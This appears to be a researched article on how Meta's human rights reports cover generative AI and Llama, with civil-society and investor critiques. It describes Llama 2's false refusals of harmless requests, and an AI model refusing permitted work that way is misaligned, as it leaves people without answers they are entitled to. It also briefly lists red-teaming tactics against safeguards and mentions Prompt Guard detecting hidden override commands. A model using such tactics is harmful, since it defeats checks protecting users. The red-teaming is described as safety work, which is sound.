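# Generative AI and Llama in Meta's Annual Human Rights Reports

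## What the reports are and the 2022 risk assessment behind them

Meta, the American company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, publishes a yearly report on how its products and decisions affect human rights. The early editions deal mostly with social media issues such as hate speech, elections, armed conflict and government demands for user data. From the 2023 edition on, Meta also describes how it looks for and reduces risks in Llama, its family of large language models, and in its generative AI products, which write text or make images on request. Outsiders can download Llama's weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) under Meta's licence.

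The reports are Meta's statements about itself. They are based on two older documents, a human rights policy from 2021 and a company-wide risk assessment from 2022. Both predate the generative AI products that the later editions discuss.

### A promise to report every year

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta later in 2021, launched its first human rights policy on 16 March that year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces first corporate human rights policy*. In the October 2022 copy of its *Corporate Human Rights Policy*, Meta commits to respecting human rights as set out in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs). It also promises to report every year on how it is addressing its human rights impacts, including what it has learned from human rights due diligence. Due diligence here means the continuing process of finding, preventing,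 reducing and reporting the harm a company may do to people's rights.

Meta has promised to report to the public every year, but not to publish the due diligence behind those reports. It says it "may also occasionally choose" to publish an individual piece of due diligence if it believes that doing so would advance the field, and adds that its due diligence goes beyond what it discloses. A subject's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that Meta did no work on it.

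The passages on AI are short. Meta writes that human rights guide how it builds, tests and deploys AI products. It recognises the importance of the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and quotes their recommendation that those who make and run AI systems respect human rights throughout a system's life. It also points to a Responsible AI team of ethicists, social scientists, policy specialists and engineers, which concentrated on fairness and inclusion. The policy applies the same general commitments to AI as to everything else the company does. It sets no test that a model must pass before release and does not require Meta to publish any AI-specific information.

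In *Facebook's Inch Deep, Mile-Wide Human Rights Policy*, the free-expression group PEN America welcomed the policy's reference to the OECD principles but noted that the policy does not address algorithmic transparency, even though one of those principles calls for disclosure that lets people understand and challenge AI-based outcomes. The web version of Meta's *Corporate Human Rights Policy* still included the AI passage in August 2026.

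### The five editions

Meta lists five editions on its human rights website.

| Edition | Period covered | Published | Numbered pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2021 | January 2020 to December 2021 | 14 July 2022 | – |
| 2022 | January to December 2022 | September 2023 | 54 |
| 2023 | January to December 2023 | September 2024 | 56 |
| 2024 | January to December 2024 | December 2025 | 65 |
| 2025 | January to December 2025 | August 2026 | 34 |

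The publication months given for the four later editions come from the files' web addresses. The 2024 edition came out more than eleven months after the end of the year it covers, which is a long time in AI. The next edition came out sooner after the end of its year but has about half as many pages. In it, Meta (2026) says it "shortened and simplified" the report while still trying to give a representative picture.

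The first edition followed years of criticism. The Star's *Facebook, Instagram release report on efforts to protect rights* (2022) mentioned the accusation that Meta's business model favours extremist content because such content holds users' attention. Sissons and Levine, two members of Meta's human rights staff, announced the edition in *A Closer Look*. They called it a "first take" at a kind of disclosure that few companies attempted, and said that readers could expect it regularly, like the company's sustainability report.

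### What the UN standard asks of a company

The UN Human Rights Council adopted the UNGPs in 2011. Meta chose to commit to them, as they are not a treaty and do not by themselves legally bind companies. Principle 15 contains their basic idea, that companies need to "know and show" that they respect human rights. Meta (2022) says that this principle inspired the first edition.

Under Principle 17, a company should assess its actual and potential impacts on people, act on the findings, track whether its response works, and communicate how it is dealing with the impacts. The United Nations says in its commentary that a company should begin this work as early as possible in the development of a new activity. The company may include the work in its ordinary risk management, but only if it considers risks to the people affected and not just to the business.

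Assessment is the subject of Principle 18. A company should draw on human rights expertise, from inside or outside, and consult the groups that its activities may affect. The aim, according to the commentary, is to find the "specific impacts on specific people" in the setting where the company operates. The commentary also deals with timing. Because human rights situations change, a company should assess its impacts:

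- before a new activity or relationship;
- before a major decision or change, such as a market entry, a product launch or a policy change;
- when its operating environment changes, or when it expects a change;
- periodically throughout the life of the activity.

Releasing a new chatbot or language model is a product launch, so the United Nations standard requires companies to consider how it could affect human rights beforehand. Not every release needs a human rights impact assessment, a dedicated study of how one product, policy or country operation affects people's rights. Companies can do this work within other kinds of assessment, provided that they use all internationally recognised human rights as their reference point.

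Under Principle 21, companies whose operations carry risks of severe human rights impacts should report publicly and formally on how they address them. The report should be accessible to its intended readers, appear as often as the company's impacts warrant, and give enough information to judge whether the company has responded adequately to "the particular human rights impact involved". It should not endanger anyone or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality.

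Because of the word "particular", a general description of a company's procedures does not meet this test, however long it is. An outsider has to be able to take one harm, see what the company did about it, and judge whether that was enough. This is hard without some sign of results. Under Principle 20, companies should track their results with both qualitative and quantitative indicators. The commentary to Principle 21 says that independent verification can make a report more credible, but does not require it.

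### How the 2022 assessment worked

Under Principle 24 of the UNGPs, a company that cannot address every human rights impact at once should start with the most severe and with those that could not be repaired if action were delayed. Meta set its priorities in 2022 through what it calls a Comprehensive Human Rights Salient Risk Assessment (CSRA). A salient risk is a risk to people, not to the company, that ranks high because the possible harm is severe.

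Meta's *Human rights report* for 2022 summarises the findings of the risk assessment. Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), an outside organisation that advises companies, carried it out. BSR read the existing material, including Meta's earlier due diligence, and spoke to people inside and outside the company. It held more than a dozen meetings with civil-society groups, UN representatives and investors. The assessment covered the whole company worldwide and started from all internationally recognised human rights.

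BSR and Meta then ranked the risks by severity and likelihood. Severity has three parts. Scope is the number of people the harm could affect, scale is how serious it would be for them, and remediability is whether a remedy could return them to their position before the harm or an equivalent one. Likelihood is the chance that the harm will happen. A harm that reaches few people may still rank high if it is grave and permanent, as when a government uses someone's messages to find and imprison them.

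The summary includes no scores and no rule for weighing the criteria against one another. Readers can see which rights ranked highest, but not by how much or which right ranked ninth.

Meta ranked *inherent* risk, the risk before any safeguard is applied. Starting there makes sense, because a company that ranked only *residual* risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, could drop a grave danger from its list by trusting its safeguards too much. But a ranking of inherent risk cannot show whether the safeguards work.

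Eight rights came out as the highest priority:

1. freedom of opinion and expression
2. privacy (including data protection)
3. equality and non-discrimination
4. life, liberty and security of person (freedom from injury and confinement)
5. the best interests of the child
6. public participation, voting and standing for election
7. freedom of association and assembly
8. health

The executive summary of the first edition listed six salient rights, leaving out health and freedom of association and assembly. The criteria hardly changed between the two lists, since Meta already defined salience by scale, scope, irremediable character and likelihood. The first edition also covered due diligence on Covid-19, and its executive summary mentioned health misinformation under freedom of expression. After 2022, Meta listed health as a separate right, with medical misinformation and content that encourages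 self-harm among the risks to it.

### One right from start to finish: privacy

For each of the eight rights, Meta prints a table that lists examples of inherent risks from the assessment beside examples of what Meta does about them. Meta calls the risks potential and adds that nobody should read the report as a claim that any particular person suffered harm.

The left column has three entries under privacy, which Meta describes as a necessary condition for other rights such as freedom of expression. Governments may make overbroad or unnecessary demands for user data. People may use Meta's apps to publish or harvest others' private information. Meta or outside companies may use sensitive personal data to target advertising.

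In advertising, for example, the inherent risk is that an advertiser targets people using information they would rather keep private. Meta says that in response it consulted civil rights experts and policymakers, gave users more control over the advertisements they see, and removed targeting options on topics that people may find sensitive. It says it was also developing technology to collect less data. Meta also lists a system built with the US Department of Justice to distribute housing advertisements more equitably, although this has more to do with discrimination than with privacy. By Meta's account, the assessment treated the advertising risks as "nuanced", since a business model built on advertising can endanger privacy, but safeguards can reduce the danger while small firms keep their access to customers.

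The 2022 edition defines residual risk, the risk that remains after Meta's measures, but does not rate it for any of the eight rights. For example, Meta does not say how easily an advertiser can still reach people by a sensitive trait through the remaining targeting options. Readers can therefore see what Meta did about targeted advertising but cannot judge whether it was enough, which Principle 21 is meant to make possible.

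Meta can provide such a figure in some areas. It says that it removed about 50 million pieces of hate speech from Facebook in 2022, and that hate speech made up less than 0.02% of the content people viewed on Facebook and Instagram. The second figure is Meta's own measurement, but it reflects what got past the safeguards, and the privacy table has no comparable figure.

Meta (2025) returned to the subject in the 2024 edition, explaining that some risk "will always remain" because digital technology changes quickly and third parties are responsible for much of what happens on its services. This is surely true, as it would be of any large platform, but it does not indicate how much risk remains for any one right.

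### Where generative AI appears

The published summary of the 2022 assessment mentions generative AI once. In the right-hand column under equality and non-discrimination, Meta lists its work on "reducing the prevalence of harmful language in generative AI applications" among its responses to hateful content. None of the inherent risks listed for the eight rights mentions generative AI. Elsewhere in the summary, AI is mostly an enforcement tool that Meta uses to find hate speech and fake accounts.

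The only other place the term appears in the 2022 edition is the foreword, where two Meta executives promise to stay alert to emerging risks as such tools develop. A separate chapter on AI is more relevant, although it does not use the term. In it, Meta says that AI poses "novel human rights risks": models may be biased, may "generate problematic content", or may remove too much lawful speech. Meta does not rank these risks or present them as findings of the assessment.

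In the 2024 edition, Meta again prints a table of risks "identified in CSRA", which now includes, under privacy, the risk that generative AI models may process personal data in ways that people neither expect nor understand. The 2022 summary has no such entry. Since Meta describes both lists as examples, BSR may well have identified the risk in 2022 and Meta may have left it out of the summary. Meta may also have added it later under the old heading. It is unclear from the published texts which happened. The entry is gone from the 2025 edition, where Meta does not mention AI in any of the inherent risks it lists, although it does in several of the measures beside them.

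Meta has nonetheless used the eight rights to frame everything it has since reported about AI. In the 2023 edition, it matched each right to the chapters that deal with it. It listed the new AI chapter only under equality and non-discrimination, although Meta also names freedom of expression and privacy as relevant in that chapter. The 2025 edition, which covers the year Meta released Llama 4, is still "grounded in" the 2022 assessment.

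## Meta's case: the due diligence it describes for generative AI and Llama

The 2022 assessment barely covers generative AI, so Meta's case depends on the practices it has reported since 2023. Meta publishes Llama for other people to build on and also runs its own products, above all the Meta AI assistant in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It can correct the model or add a filter in its own products at any time, but it cannot do this to a copy of Llama that someone has already downloaded.

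### The argument for open release

Open release means publishing a model's weights so that others can run and change it. Meta calls this open source. In the 2024 edition, Meta lists four benefits for human rights:

1. People can download an open model and run it offline, which weakens any later government demand to restrict its answers.
2. Developers can more easily build small, efficient models, which lowers barriers for underserved communities and supports economic, social and cultural rights.
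3. Developers can adapt a model to local languages and settings, in line with the right to equality.
4. Anyone can examine a model for risks, which helps research into safeguards.

The censorship argument is the most distinctive. If a government orders Meta to stop its chatbot from discussing a protest and Meta complies, a copy of Llama on a laptop in that country will still answer as it did before. People don't have this protection with a model they can reach only through its maker's servers.

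Language is a large part of the case for local adaptation. Meta employees, writing in their own name in Just Security's *AI's Potential to Advance Human Rights?*, point out that only 12 languages are strongly represented on the internet and that about 55% of online content is in English. As an example of adaptation, Meta cites Llama-Suho, which trains Llama on Korean data to improve safeguards in Korean. It also cites Vax-Llama, a chatbot that gives information on vaccination. Meta does not report how many people these projects helped. It does say that developers had downloaded Llama models more than 650 million times by the end of 2024, but that figure does not show who benefited.

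In the 2023 edition, Meta also acknowledged the risk that developers "may ignore Meta's responsible use instructions and deploy models in unsafe ways". Neither a government nor Meta can easily change a copy that runs offline, which protects against censorship but also creates this risk. Meta responds that everyone who builds with AI shares responsibility for safety. It tests the model, sets rules and supplies tools, and developers have to follow the rules and use the tools.

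Meta also does not treat open release as automatic. In its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, Meta (2023) wrote that open licences do not suit every model. In *Our responsible approach to Meta AI and Meta Llama 3*, Meta (2024) said it would decide whether to release its largest Llama 3 model after further safety evaluations. In July 2024, it released a 405-billion-parameter model as part of Llama 3.1 and said it was also expanding its tests to cover catastrophic risks.

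### Testing and training before release

One of Meta's main methods is red-teaming, which means trying to make a model produce harmful output before release so that the faults can be fixed. Employees, contract workers and outside firms red-teamed Llama 2 in 2023. Meta grouped the risks into three categories: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity (such as discrimination and self-harm), and unqualified medical, financial or legal advice. The testers tried to get round the model's safeguards with role play, false premises, misspellings and languages other than English. Meta also tested whether the model could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It described the findings as marginal and said it had dealt with them.

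In August 2023 Meta also entered its model in a public exercise at DEFCON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. Meta had released Llama 2 the month before, so the results came too late for that release but could still help with later work.

In 2024, Meta ran automated and manual tests on Llama 3 in areas such as weapons, cyber attacks and child exploitation. Where it found weaknesses, it fine-tuned the model, training it further on examples of safe and helpful answers to risky questions. People also judged which of the model's answers were better and safer, and Meta used their judgments in training. Meta then repeated the tests to see whether the changes had worked.

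Meta says it left out or removed training data from certain sources known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. In the 2024 edition, it adds that it tested training data for properties that could lead to harmful output, including whether a dataset represented different demographic groups.

Retesting a model after each change is sound practice and should show how much each change helped. Meta publishes some test results in its research papers and model cards, but the AI chapters of the human rights reports contain no before-and-after figures.

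### Rules and tools for developers

Anyone who uses Llama must accept the Acceptable Use Policy in its licence. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits people from using the model, or allowing others to use it, for purposes such as terrorism or the exploitation of children. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* opens with the same prohibitions. When Meta released Llama 2, it set up an email address for reporting violations. These reports matter because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers.

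Since 2023, Meta has also published advice for developers on preparing data, fine-tuning, and checking a model's inputs and outputs. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), issued in July for Llama 3.1, says the company had not "safety tuned" the model for languages beyond the eight it supports. Developers may adapt it to other languages, but they are responsible for doing so safely. This complicates the case for local adaptation, because many of the communities that stand to gain most speak those other languages, and the developers who serve them must do safety work that Meta has already done for larger languages.

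Three free tools can help them.

| Tool | What it does | When Meta offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Checks users' prompts and the model's answers for harmful content | 2023; the 2025 version handles both text and images |
| Prompt Guard | Detects attempts to override a model's instructions, including commands hidden in a document or web page | 2024; second version in 2025 |
| Code Shield | Reduces the chance that a model will produce insecure computer code | 2024 |

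Llama Guard is a language model that developers run alongside the main one. Developers can customise the tools and use them together or separately. Meta gives a result for one of the tools, reporting that Code Shield prevented tens of thousands of potentially insecure suggestions from Meta's internal coding model from the start of 2024 to April.

### Optional filters and the "systems-based approach"

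With Llama 3, in April 2024, Meta began to emphasise what it calls a systems-based approach, which spreads safeguards across the whole product instead of putting them all inside the model. Meta argues that only a model's maker can apply some measures effectively, while others work only when a developer fits them to a particular use.

In the 2024 edition, Meta says that protections against some kinds of offensive but lawful speech became optional filters that developers can add, while protections against generating child exploitation content stayed in the model itself. Meta believes this appropriately balances freedom of expression with other rights.

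The division makes practical sense because developers need different filters. A team building a tool to detect hate speech needs a model that can discuss slurs, while a company making a homework helper for children probably wants to block them. A single filter inside the model would serve one of them badly. But if a developer adds no filters, the model lacks these protections, so users depend more on the developer's judgement.

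Meta continued this approach for Llama 4 in 2025. Meta says it filtered the data before training, applied further safeguards to the model after training, and applied others to the whole system. The 2025 edition covers these measures in one sentence and refers readers to the developer guide for details. By then Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* had become the *Developer Use Guide*, with new advice on reasoning models and on agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Meta's developer site now lists a newer family of models, Muse, beside Llama 3 and Llama 4.

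### Checks on Meta's own products

In the 2023 edition, Meta described its general process for new products. Product teams apply guidance on responsible innovation early in development, to anticipate harm to individuals, communities and society. Meta's human rights and civil rights specialists may advise them or carry out quick reviews, for example to identify the countries where a launch would be riskiest. The word "may" leaves open how often the specialists do either.

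Meta gives more detail about its assistant, Meta AI. In 2024, internal and outside experts red-teamed the assistant, and Meta tested it separately from the underlying Llama model. Filters check each prompt when a user sends it and each answer before the user sees it. If someone asks how to steal money from their boss, for example, a filter detects the request and the assistant declines to help. On disputed political questions, Meta wants the assistant to summarise the relevant views rather than offer a single opinion, though Meta admits this does not always work. Meta also says that in 2024 it revised its internal guidelines for acceptable answers to align them with international human rights standards.

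That year Meta brought the assistant to more than 40 additional countries and to new languages including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. Meta says that before launching in each country and language, it evaluated the human rights risks and did red-teaming suited to the local context. This is the closest the reports come to describing the pre-launch assessment that companies should do under the UN standard. But Meta published none of the country reviews and does not say whether any of them delayed or changed a launch.

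Meta also deals with AI-generated material that other people post. In 2024 it put "AI Info" labels on a wider range of images, video and audio. Meta says that during a group of major elections that year, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all the misinformation its fact-checkers rated. This is one of the few measured outcomes in Meta's account of AI. It suggests that AI played a modest part in the misinformation fact-checkers caught, but it doesn't measure how much they missed.

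### Government demands to restrict Meta AI

Some of the countries where Meta AI is available have weak legal protection for free expression. Meta says that in 2024 it developed a "human rights-based approach" to government demands that it restrict the assistant's answers. The approach builds on Meta's existing method for handling demands to restrict posts and on its commitments to the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of companies, civil-society groups, investors and academics that assesses how member companies handle government demands on speech and privacy.

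Meta set out the method for posts on Facebook and Instagram in the 2023 edition. It first checks whether a post breaks its own rules. If not, its lawyers ask whether the post is unlawful in that country and whether the request is procedurally valid. Meta then applies a five-part test:

- Does the law itself respect the rule of law and protect people from arbitrary treatment?
- Does the order serve an aim that international human rights law recognises as legitimate?
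- Is the restriction necessary in a democratic society?
- Is it the least restrictive way to achieve the aim?
- What outside risks would follow from the action Meta proposes to take?

If the request passes, Meta restricts the post only in the country concerned and normally tells the user. If it fails, Meta may ask for more information or take no action. Meta may also appeal an order or comply under protest.

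This method is harder to apply to a chatbot, whose answers do not exist until someone asks a question. A government would therefore probably demand limits on a whole topic rather than a single post. In the 2024 edition, Meta does not explain how it would apply the test to such a demand or say whether it has received one.

A GNI assessment offers some outside evidence on how Meta handles government demands in general. Meta reports that the GNI's board unanimously found the company had made "good faith efforts" to implement its principles, with improvement over time. The assessment covered April 2022 to December 2024, which includes Meta AI's expansion, but Meta does not say whether the assessors looked at the chatbot.

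### False refusals

Developers told Meta that Llama 2 made false refusals, meaning that it declined harmless requests because of its safety training. A model might refuse to answer "How do I kill a computer program?" because the question resembles one about killing a person. It might also refuse to discuss a classic novel that contains a slur, or to answer a basic chemistry question because of safeguards against chemical weapons.

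In the 2024 edition, Meta treats false refusals as a human rights issue because they can limit freedom of expression and access to information. This is one of the more thoughtful parts of its account, since a company that counted only harmful answers could improve its figures by having the model refuse more often, leaving people with legitimate questions without answers. For Llama 3, Meta trained the model on examples that show the difference between harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording. Meta reports "substantial progress" in 2024 for both Llama and Meta AI but gives no refusal rates in the human rights report.

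### The failures of October 2023

The 2023 edition describes in detail how some of Meta's AI products failed. In the days after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta learned from people outside the company that its machine translation had added the word "terrorist" to some users' Instagram profile bios, and that its AI sticker generator had produced images that showed Palestinians as violent.

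Meta's engineers concluded that both problems appeared related to the training data and to hallucinations, meaning output that a model makes up. Meta says it delivered an emergency fix for the translation tool within 90 minutes of learning of the fault. It added known surnames to the model to prevent hallucinations in generated images and stickers. It also fine-tuned its image models to handle a wider range of harmful conflict-related associations, and used the improved models across its products.

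By Meta's account, it responded quickly and tried to fix more than the two reported examples. Readers can follow this harm from the first complaint to the repair, which they cannot do for most of the risks in the reports. But Meta does not say how many people the faults affected or why it had not found them first in its own testing.

### Public forums and other consultation

Meta has worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab on Community Forums, in which members of the public hear from experts, discuss a question and tell Meta what they think. The first forum on generative AI, which Meta reported in the 2023 edition, was about the principles chatbots should follow. Meta later shared findings from sessions in the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain.

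In 2024 about 1,000 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Türkiye discussed AI agents in a Meta forum. They supported agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can see and control what the agent keeps. They also favoured agents adapted to their culture or region, and human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. Meta says the findings informed its approach to user controls, but does not name a feature that changed as a result. It held further forums on agents in 2025.

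These forums include people whom technology companies rarely consult, but the general public's views may not reveal the risks to a persecuted minority or a journalist. Meta's specialist consultations are more relevant to those risks. In 2023 Meta contributed to work on generative AI by B-Tech, a project of the UN human rights office. In 2024 it consulted more than 40 of its Trusted Partners, mostly civil-society groups that report harmful content, on subjects including AI chatbots.

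### Private messages and teenagers

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. An AI assistant normally has to send text to a company's servers, which would undermine that protection. In 2025 Meta introduced Private Processing, which runs optional AI features, such as message summaries and writing help, in a sealed-off cloud environment. Meta says that neither it nor WhatsApp can read the messages there, and that the system does not store them after answering.

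Private Processing does not cover everything people share with Meta. The training data for Llama 4 included public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with Meta AI, according to Meta's disclosures in the *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies large AI models.

In 2025, Meta announced that it was designing its AI products to respond safely to teenagers' prompts about suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. It also announced controls for parents, including information about the topics their children discuss with AI. The 2025 edition does not make clear which of these measures were in use by the end of the year. Meta also sued the company behind CrushAI, an app that makes fake nude images of real people without their consent.

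### The Frontier AI Framework

The 2025 edition also introduces Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its most advanced models. Meta says the framework is in line with the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the company signed in May 2024. The framework covers catastrophic harm from cyber attacks and from chemical and biological weapons, but not discrimination, privacy or freedom of expression.

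As Meta describes the process, it first identifies the catastrophes it wants to prevent and works out how different people might misuse a model to cause them, consulting outside experts where necessary. It then tests how much easier the model would make those scenarios, and adds safeguards. Finally, it assesses the residual risk and decides whether to release the model. Meta therefore has a formal step for judging that risk, at least for these catastrophes, but the 2025 edition does not give the result for Llama 4.

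## The critics' case: how civil society has judged the reports

Civil-society groups have criticised Meta's human rights reports since the first edition, which came out before Meta reported on generative AI. Their early objections were to the reports as a whole, especially what Meta left out and how little of its due diligence it published. Criticism of the AI sections began with the 2023 edition and has come from only a few groups.

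### The first edition: advertising, algorithms and India

Amnesty International called the first edition "cursory and selective". It objected mainly that Meta had left out its business model. Meta makes its money from targeted advertising, so it has reason to collect ever more personal data and to keep people on its platforms. Amnesty argued that Meta's algorithms amplify hateful posts because such posts hold people's attention. It cited UN experts' finding that Facebook played a role in the dehumanisation of Rohingya Muslims in Myanmar. If Amnesty is right, a report on individual rules and removals addresses only the effects of Meta's business model.

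Meta partly answered this criticism in the 2022 edition, calling the risks of advertising "nuanced" and listing limits it had placed on targeting. Those limits affect how advertisers reach people, but they do not address Amnesty's argument about algorithms that reward engagement.

The other dispute was about India, the country with the most Facebook users. Meta had commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to carry out a human rights impact assessment there. Rights groups demanded the full text in January 2022, but Meta published only a summary in the first edition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Digital rights defenders critique Meta’s first annual human rights report* (2022) includes several reactions. Ratik Asokan of India Civil Watch International, who took part in the assessment, saw the summary as an attempt to "whitewash" the findings. Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch called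 it "selective". Meta said it was studying the firm's recommendations but did not commit to carrying them out, though it had made that commitment after other assessments.

Asked about the difference, Meta's human rights director, Miranda Sissons, pointed to UN guidance that reporting should not endanger people or breach legitimate commercial confidentiality. Principle 21 of the UNGPs does allow for this, but it is a better reason to redact passages than to withhold a whole document. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Meta*, asked the company to remove only what was strictly necessary to protect the people involved, and to show the groups that contribute to an assessment all the findings, including any that Meta cannot publish. In comments carried by Dawn (2022), Asokan suggested that Meta could at least release the law firm's own executive summary.

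Access Now's *From Palestine To India, Meta Must Step Up* warned of an "alarming precedent" for a second assessment, BSR's review of how Meta had treated Palestinian content. Meta was more open about that review. According to its *Proxy Statement* (2026), it disclosed BSR's recommendations with its response, and published its final update on them in December 2025.

In Ekō's *Letter to Meta shareholders* (2023), rights groups took the India complaint to investors and urged them to vote for disclosure at that year's annual meeting. In a reply about the year's shareholder proposals, Meta referred readers to its proxy statement and annual human rights report. The India dispute is not about AI, but Meta also has not published the country reviews it says it did before launching Meta AI.

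### The 2023 edition: how Meta makes its models

Few groups appear to have published a response to the 2023 edition. One response is Manushya Foundation's *On Meta’s human rights public relations report* (2024), by a rights group that works in Southeast Asia. The foundation objected that Meta presented AI as a tool for advancing human rights while ignoring how companies make it. It raised three subjects:

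- **Data.** Around the time the edition came out, Meta admitted training AI on the public posts and photos of adult Australian users, who could not opt out as Europeans could.
- **Labour.** Workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines label content for less than two dollars an hour, and Meta dismissed moderators in Kenya who had tried to form a union.
- **Energy and water.** The foundation cited an estimate of about 272 tonnes of carbon dioxide for training one large language model, and said that data centres drain local water supplies.

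The foundation expected Meta to reply that these events fell outside the year covered. That would be a fair answer about the Australian admission, which came in 2024, but it would not excuse the silence about Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 and called open without ever publishing the training data. The evidence on labour and energy is less direct, because it concerns the industry or Meta's content moderation rather than who labelled data for Llama or how much power its training used.

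Meta answers some of these criticisms elsewhere. Its board told shareholders in 2026 that the company's privacy policy and other disclosures explain how it uses information to train AI, and that it reports its data centres' energy consumption. In the 2025 edition, Meta says it released free software that blurs or greys out disturbing images for reviewers. This may make the work less distressing, but the foundation's complaint was also about pay and the right to organise.

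### SMEX on the 2024 edition

The most detailed criticism of an edition with a large AI section comes from SMEX, a digital rights organisation that works in West Asia and North Africa. It wrote that the AI section "feels more like an attempt to advertise Meta's new products", with only limited and generic mention of safeguards. SMEX did not assess the safeguards individually or say which it found inadequate. It objected to the section's proportions, because the account starts from the product rather than from the people it might harm, as a human rights report should.

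SMEX also found the 2024 edition as a whole "descriptive rather than analytical". An analytical report would explain which risks were gravest, whether Meta's tools reduced them and what the company still could not prevent, as well as listing the tools it built and the experts it consulted. One of SMEX's examples is a system that Meta tested during the conflict in Sudan, which identifies the dialect of an Arabic post and sends it to a reviewer likely to understand it. SMEX welcomed the recognition that Arabic is not uniform, but asked whether Meta would use the system anywhere else.

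Meta says it has become faster at answering reports from its Trusted Partners. SMEX, which runs a helpdesk for people with digital safety problems, says that its experience and that of similar helpdesks in the region suggest otherwise. SMEX gives no response times, so the disagreement is unresolved.

SMEX also complains that Meta "boasts" in the elections section about new channels through which authorities can ask it to remove content, including content that breaks Meta's own rules rather than national law. When Meta removes a post under national law, it blocks the post only in that country and counts the request in its transparency reports. When it removes a post under its own rules, the post disappears worldwide. SMEX says Meta did not explain which authorities were using the new channels.

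SMEX's remaining objections are about timing. Meta published the 2024 edition in December 2025, fifteen months after the previous one and just before the holidays, which SMEX thinks may have been meant to limit scrutiny. It offers no evidence of that motive, and Meta published the next edition only eight months later. But the delay meant that the report's account of Meta's 2024 election safeguards was out of date when it appeared. Meta had since partly dismantled that system, having announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful conduct. SMEX concluded that the change "most likely" cancelled out whatever Meta had improved.

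The 2024 edition omits the changes because Meta limited it to what the company did in 2024, but this still leaves the edition out of date. Meta addresses the changes in the 2025 edition, where it says that it assessed the risks beforehand and considered other safeguards, such as user reports, and that it still works with independent fact-checkers outside the United States. The edition does not include the assessment's findings.

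The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions, had already said in April 2025 that Meta announced the changes hastily, without confirming whether it had done human rights due diligence, according to the Anti-Defamation League and JLens' *Proxy Memorandum* (2026). In its statement on the board's decisions, Meta welcomed those that left up or restored posts but did not address those that called for removals, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025).

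These changes were about content moderation, so the criticism applies mainly to the report as a whole. But they also affect one of the few results in Meta's account of AI, its figure for the share of AI content in election misinformation. Meta based that figure on its fact-checkers' ratings, and it no longer gets such ratings for the United States.

### A more radical objection

Jean Linis-Dinco, the Manushya Foundation's digital rights adviser, also responded to the 2024 edition in *Meta's Yet Another PR Stunt*. Linis-Dinco called the AI section a "sales pitch" written for investors, citing Meta's stated aim of building "personal superintelligence" and the long list of Llama versions and products. The piece repeats the foundation's earlier questions about data, labour and the environment, and also asks whose languages and dialects Meta uses as training material and whether their speakers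 consented.

In the 2025 edition, Meta reports that it released speech recognition models that year for more than 1,600 languages, including 500 for which little data exists. Its technology can now serve a wider range of people, but that doesn't establish whether those people agreed to supply the data.

Linis-Dinco and SMEX agree on much of what is wrong with the AI section but want different things. SMEX wants Meta to meet the UNGPs. Linis-Dinco calls the same principles "toothless" and asks why companies are allowed to build AI on this scale at all, especially when they combine it with advertising and surveillance. A more analytical report could satisfy SMEX but would not satisfy Linis-Dinco, who sees the reports as a way for Meta to gain legitimacy.

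Neither piece includes a reply from Meta. No civil-society group appears to have published a detailed assessment of the 2025 edition in the months after it came out in August 2026.

### What investors have asked for

Some shareholders have asked Meta for the kind of analysis that SMEX found missing. For the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, Azzad Asset Management proposed a report "assessing the effectiveness of Meta's human rights due diligence". The full wording is limited to content moderation that worsens mass human rights violations in conflict-affected and high-risk areas, with an emphasis on Gaza, and does not mention AI.

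Meta's board opposed the proposal, arguing that another report was unnecessary because Meta already follows the approach of the UNGPs, had published a human rights report in each of the past four years, and had reported on its response to BSR's Palestine review. However, Azzad had asked whether the due diligence works, and publishing reports regularly does not show whether it does.

Two other proposals dealt directly with AI. One sought a yearly report on the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in Meta's AI, as worded in PRI's *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, an entry in an investor network's database. It would also have required Meta to explain how it measures whether its precautions work. The other called for a data protection impact assessment of generative AI chatbots.

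All of these proposals failed, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 61% of the voting power, so no proposal can pass against his wishes. In *Meta AGM Results* (2026), the Mr. CorpGov newsletter therefore recalculated the results without his shares.

| Proposal in May 2026 | Votes in favour | In favour, without Zuckerberg's shares |
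|---|---|---|
| AI data usage oversight | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Antisemitism and hate on Meta's platforms | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Effectiveness of human rights due diligence | 4.2% | 13.6% |

About a third of the other votes thus went to the proposal on AI data. The due diligence proposal did much worse, but its focus on Gaza makes it a poor guide to whether investors want Meta's AI due diligence tested. Support for AI data oversight is also not new, since PRI lists an earlier proposal with the same request that won 9.93%. A proposal for more disclosure about data collection and advertising, close to Amnesty's original objection, won 10.86%, according to PRI's *Report on data collection and advertising practices at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

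### Independent scores

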